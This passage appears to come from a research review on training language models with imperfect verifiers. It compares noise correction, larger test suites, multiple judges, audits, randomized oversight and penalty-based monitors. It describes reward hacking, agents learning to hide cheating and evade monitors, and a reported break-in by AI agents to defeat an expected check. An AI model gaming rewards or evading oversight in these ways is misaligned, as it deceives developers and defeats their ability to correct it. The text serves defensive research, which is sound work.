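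In another study, the answer key contained wrong answers that the model tended to give. The correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates, because the errors depended on the question and the response.

The same problem arises if a policy can raise p. Suppose the verifier accepts any response containing a certain phrase, and half of all wrong responses now contain it. The verifier still accepts 10 per cent of the other wrong responses, so p has risen from 0.1 to 0.55. If the developer updates the formula to match, accepted responses get a reward of 1.8 and rejected ones get −2.2. Correct responses still average 1 and wrong ones 0. But the formula corrects only the average over all wrong responses. A wrong response with the phrase always gets 1.8, so the policy earns more by using the phrase than by solving the problem.

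### More tests and better verifiers

Developers can also reduce the errors in the feedback itself. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9 per cent. Checking every test suite this thoroughly takes a lot of work, but a small sample of programs can show which suites most need it. Zhang found that he could predict which suites would reward wrong code by examining 16 programs per task, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the problem.

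A more accurate verifier may improve training only slightly. xVerify, a model trained to compare answers, was far more accurate than a popular answer matcher, yet using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. TinyV uses less computation because it runs a small model only when the matcher rejects an answer. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6 per cent. This corrects some of the matcher's most common mistakes, which are rejections of correct answers, but the small model can also accept wrong answers, and its developers did not report how often it does.

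Repairing known flaws can leave similar ones in place. Researchers retrained a language-model judge on symbols and phrases that had fooled it, which cut the average number of false positives during policy training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses they had seen. A new search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time.

Known outcomes can also improve a judge's instructions. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used examples of successful and failed agent runs to rewrite a judge's criteria automatically. With the rewritten criteria, the judge passed 11.5 per cent of failed runs on customer-service tasks, compared with 17.3 per cent under generic criteria. But the difference came from only three runs, and the judge's overall agreement with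 the true outcomes did not improve significantly.

Hiding the tests stops an agent from reading the expected answers and copying them. But if the hidden tests still determine the reward, training will favour any trick that passes them. Developers can avoid this by using hidden tests only for evaluation, much as American states could compare their results with a test that had no stakes. Tests used this way can reveal cheating but do not discourage it, because they do not affect the reward.

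### Several judges

Asking several language models to judge each response helps less than you might expect from the number of judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models together gave about as much information as two independent votes, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

A standard formula shows how this happens. If n judges are equally reliable and the correlation between any two judges' errors is c, averaging their scores reduces error as much as averaging

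n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent judges would. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is about 2. With 100 judges it is still below 2.3, so recruiting more judges of the same kind achieves almost nothing. Adding a judge that makes different mistakes, such as a test suite or a person, is likely to help more.

Some statistical methods for combining votes try to allow for the judges' shared mistakes. One such method beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but in the study of nine judges, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent voting. Neither study tested its method in training, where a policy could learn to exploit the judges' shared weaknesses.

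### What the training record cannot show

An audit determines whether a response is correct, for example by having an expert check it. Since audits are costly, Moya and colleagues asked whether developers could instead study the training process to find wrong responses that the verifier had accepted. They assumed that the verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and that the developer has a complete record of prompts, responses, rewards and policy changes.

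Suppose the verifier accepts responses A and B and rejects everything else. In one case, both A and B are correct, and in another, only A is. If training starts from the same policy and makes the same random choices, it produces the same responses and rewards in both cases, and so the same policy changes, which makes the two training records identical. A monitor that uses only the training record must therefore raise an alarm in both cases or in neither, and it will be wrong in one of them.

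Knowing that either A or B is wrong is not enough to solve the problem, because the record does not show which. Making B less likely reduces errors if B is wrong, but reduces correct responses if A is wrong. Moya and colleagues proved that no method based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing correct responses. This applies to KL penalties and other methods that use only the policy and the verifier's rewards.

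The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible pattern of errors, but some monitors may still work in practice. A reviewer who sees a program returning stored answers can recognise the cheating because the reviewer knows what the task is for. That knowledge provides information about correctness that the verifier's rewards do not contain.

Moya and colleagues also examined when errors that the verifier accepts spread. In a simple case with one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, the error's share of accepted responses grows if and only if it is already more common than the correct response. In a more elaborate simulation, correctness improved when errors made up 10 per cent of accepted responses at the start. It rose and then fell when they made up 30 per cent, and fell throughout when they made up half. The verifier's reward increased in all three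 cases.

### Using audits to correct training

Audits can show training which accepted responses to avoid. Let g be the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises the verifier's reward fastest, and let h be the direction that most quickly raises the probability of the errors that audits have found. Ordinary training follows g. Moya and colleagues instead use

update = g − λ × (h − ((h·g)/(g·g)) × g),

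where λ sets the strength of the correction. The part in the outer brackets is what remains of h after removing any movement along g. Subtracting it does not change how fast the acceptance rate rises at that moment. Since every accepted response is either correct or an error, any slowdown in errors brings an equal speed-up in correct responses.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.5, 1). Ordinary training raises the acceptance rate by 1 unit, half from correct responses and half from errors. With λ at 1, the correction subtracts (0, 1), so the update is (1, −1). The acceptance rate still rises by 1 unit, but errors fall by 0.5 and correct responses rise by 1.5.

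To test the method, Moya and colleagues trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the right two digits but was otherwise wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the trained model's responses to new prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 per cent were correct when audits covered every accepted response, and 95.2 per cent when they covered a quarter.

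The small loss from auditing fewer responses is encouraging, but the experiment favored the method. The model had one obvious way to cheat, and its initial training examples already included many cases of it, so even a small sample of audits would include many. If only one accepted response in 1,000 contained a new kind of error, a developer who audited 100 accepted responses would have less than a one-in-ten chance of finding one. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that audits are accurate and cover every accepted error the policy produces, although partial coverage can be enough if the audited errors resemble the rest.

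The frequency of audits also matters. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, policies that would have stopped improving kept improving, but more slowly, when a perfect check was used at every tenth training step. Preventing collapse required a perfect check at every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the phrase that fooled the ordinary verifier.

Audits can be more effective when they are targeted. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained on their own majority answers instead of an answer key. Providing correct answers for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

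But a predictable way of choosing which reports to check can create a new bias. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company whose AI system is less precise than the company advertises. If people check surprising reports more often, the company has a reason to make the system say what they already expect, even when the system's evidence supports a different conclusion. Auditing some reports at random would weaken this incentive.

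### Unpredictable measurement

Keeping people uncertain about which measures will count can discourage them from concentrating on one. The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer analysed this in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), which extends the kind of model Holmstrom and Milgrom used for teachers' bonuses.

Suppose an employee has ten hours to divide between two tasks. The employer needs both done, but the employee finds one slightly easier, and the employer doesn't know which. If the employer pays £50 an hour for either task, the employee spends all ten hours on the easier one and earns £500. Suppose instead that the employer pays £100 an hour for only one task, chosen by a coin toss after the work is done. Ten hours on one task then earn either £1,000 or nothing, while five hours on each earn £500 for certain. An employee who dislikes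 risk will probably split the time evenly.

Ederer and his co-authors found that such opaque schemes produce more balanced effort than transparent ones but expose workers to more risk for the same total effort. Opacity is more likely to be worthwhile if the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker only slightly prefers one. The employer may have to pay workers more to compensate for the risk. Pay can also be unfair. If one employee spends six hours on the first task and four on the second, and another does the reverse, they may be equally useful, but one will earn £600 and the other £400, depending on the coin toss.

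A worker who does not mind risk has no reason to split the time, because both choices earn £500 on average. The same is true of a policy trained to maximise its average reward. Gans and Holden (2026) note in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that a developer can choose how sensitive an AI agent is to risk in its score, which an employer cannot do with people. They also warn that random scoring can equalise an agent's measured performance on different tasks without equalising its real performance.

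Random audits are more promising for AI agents than random scoring. In Gans and Holden's model, rare audits deter every kind of agent if three conditions hold: evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot find out beforehand whether an audit will take place, and the developer can make the penalty as large as necessary. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no penalty or audit rate deters every agent.

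The second condition sets a minimum audit rate. Suppose a violation is worth 1 to an agent, and the agent can pay 0.2 to find out whether an audit is coming. It can then violate the rules when no audit is due and comply otherwise. If audits cover half of all cases, it gains 0.5 on average from these violations and pays 0.2 for the information. To make this strategy unprofitable, audits must cover at least 80 per cent of cases, however severe the penalty.

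Secrecy can also encourage agents to investigate the checks. According to Gans and Holden, many of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 already had the answers they needed, but kept attacking to defeat a check they expected on how they had obtained them. OpenAI's grader did not perform such a check.

Full disclosure also has risks. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) studied groups of AI agents that monitored one another while some agents attacked the system. Telling every agent about monitoring and punishment increased the losses, because agents could also see when misconduct went unpunished. A developer could publish the rules and warn that some cases will be audited, but keep secret which ones.

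### Penalties when detection is imperfect

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses training in which an agent receives a reward for completing a task and a penalty if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Training favours breaking the rule if doing so earns more on average, after penalties, than following it.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a task. It succeeds 30 per cent of the time if it obeys the rules and 90 per cent of the time if it breaks them. The monitor catches one violation in ten, and the penalty is 2. Breaking the rules earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.7, compared with 0.3 for obeying them. Raising the penalty to 8 reduces the average reward for breaking the rules to 0.1, which is less than the reward for obeying them. But if the agent learns to evade the monitor and its chance of being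 caught falls to 5 per cent, breaking the rules earns 0.5, which is again more than obeying them.

Baum argues that an agent trained this way may come to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of evidence about what people want. Further training can make it better at evading the monitor, and so less safe. Separate training in good behaviour may not help if the agent can tell the two kinds of training apart and follows the rules only in one. Baum thinks better monitors would help, but would leave developers in a contest where even one loss might be unacceptable.

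*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) shows how a penalty can lead to hidden cheating. In its model, every flagged attempt loses its reward of 1 and also receives a penalty. Suppose the monitor flags 60 per cent of open cheating, 20 per cent of hidden cheating and 5 per cent of honest work. Hiding the cheating lowers the payoff by 0.5, and the effort of honest work lowers it by 0.85. The table shows the average payoff.

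| Fine | Open cheating | Hidden cheating | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.80 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

With a fine of 1, the agent still cheats, but the monitor would report far less cheating than with no fine. A fine of 2 makes honest work the best choice, but only because the monitor flags hidden cheating more often than honest work. If it flagged both 5 per cent of the time, raising the fine would reduce both payoffs equally, so no fine could make honesty the better choice.

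Raising a penalty may also have little effect on training. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, so if seven of eight responses earn 1 and the other breaks a rule, that response has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 2 or 2,000. *TAP* (2026) tested penalties four and eight times larger than the original on agents that could check for danger before acting. Most risky episodes still ended in a violation, and the agents rarely checked. Gans and Holden's result about rare audits depends on the size of the penalty affecting the agent's training, so a developer who uses GRPO would have to change the method as well as the penalty.

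Some experiments support a more optimistic view of monitors than Baum's. *HACKTRACE* (2026) used a monitor that reads a model's internal states and subtracted a multiple of its suspicion score from the reward. After ordinary training of a 14-billion-parameter model, 95.9 per cent of the programs that passed the tests involved cheating, compared with 4.0 per cent after training with the penalty. The monitor added about 0.1 seconds to a training step of 107 seconds. But the model learned to evade a simpler monitor that scored the words in the code.

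The main experiment lasted only 120 steps, so it is weak evidence that the monitor would withstand much longer training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also found that monitors could greatly reduce reward hacking in three test environments, but that models could learn to evade even highly accurate ones. Monitors suppressed hacking better when they gave the policy more information to learn from, but the policy also evaded those monitors more often. These results are consistent with Baum's argument that a better monitor does not remove the incentive to evade it, but they show that penalties can be useful in practice.

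Developers can also reduce what an agent gains by cheating. Including easier problems in training sometimes reduced reward hacking, perhaps because the agent could earn rewards without cheating. Gans and Holden suggest giving agents credit for stopping when a task has no permitted solution. If stopping earns nothing on such a task, cheating takes no effort, and the only penalty for cheating is losing the reward, an agent has nothing to lose by trying to cheat. They found that most of the tasks the agents discussed before the Hugging Face break-in were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

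### Which method suits which error

Developers often do not know in advance which kind of error a verifier makes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring its false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. A false-positive rate that rises during training suggests that the policy is learning to cause the errors, but it may also mean that the remaining wrong answers are harder to detect. None of the methods they reviewed had been shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

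The table also includes adversarial errors, which an agent causes by hiding evidence or interfering with a check. A developer who can predict how people or agents will respond can also use rules fitted to account for manipulation, like those tested on phone users in Kenya.

| Method | Random error | Systematic error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise correction | Suitable if the error rates are known | Fails if the policy can trigger the error | Fails |
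| More tests or a better verifier | Reduces it | Fixes known flaws | Helps if the agent cannot alter the tests |
| Several judges | Helps if their mistakes differ | Little help with shared biases | Little help if one trick fools them all |
| Audits | Measure the error rate | Suitable if the sample includes the error | Help if the evidence survives |
| Unpredictable checks | No direct help | Help if the checks cover the flaw | Deter if the agent cannot foresee them |
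| Penalties | May punish honest work | Help if the monitor recognises the flaw | May encourage concealment |
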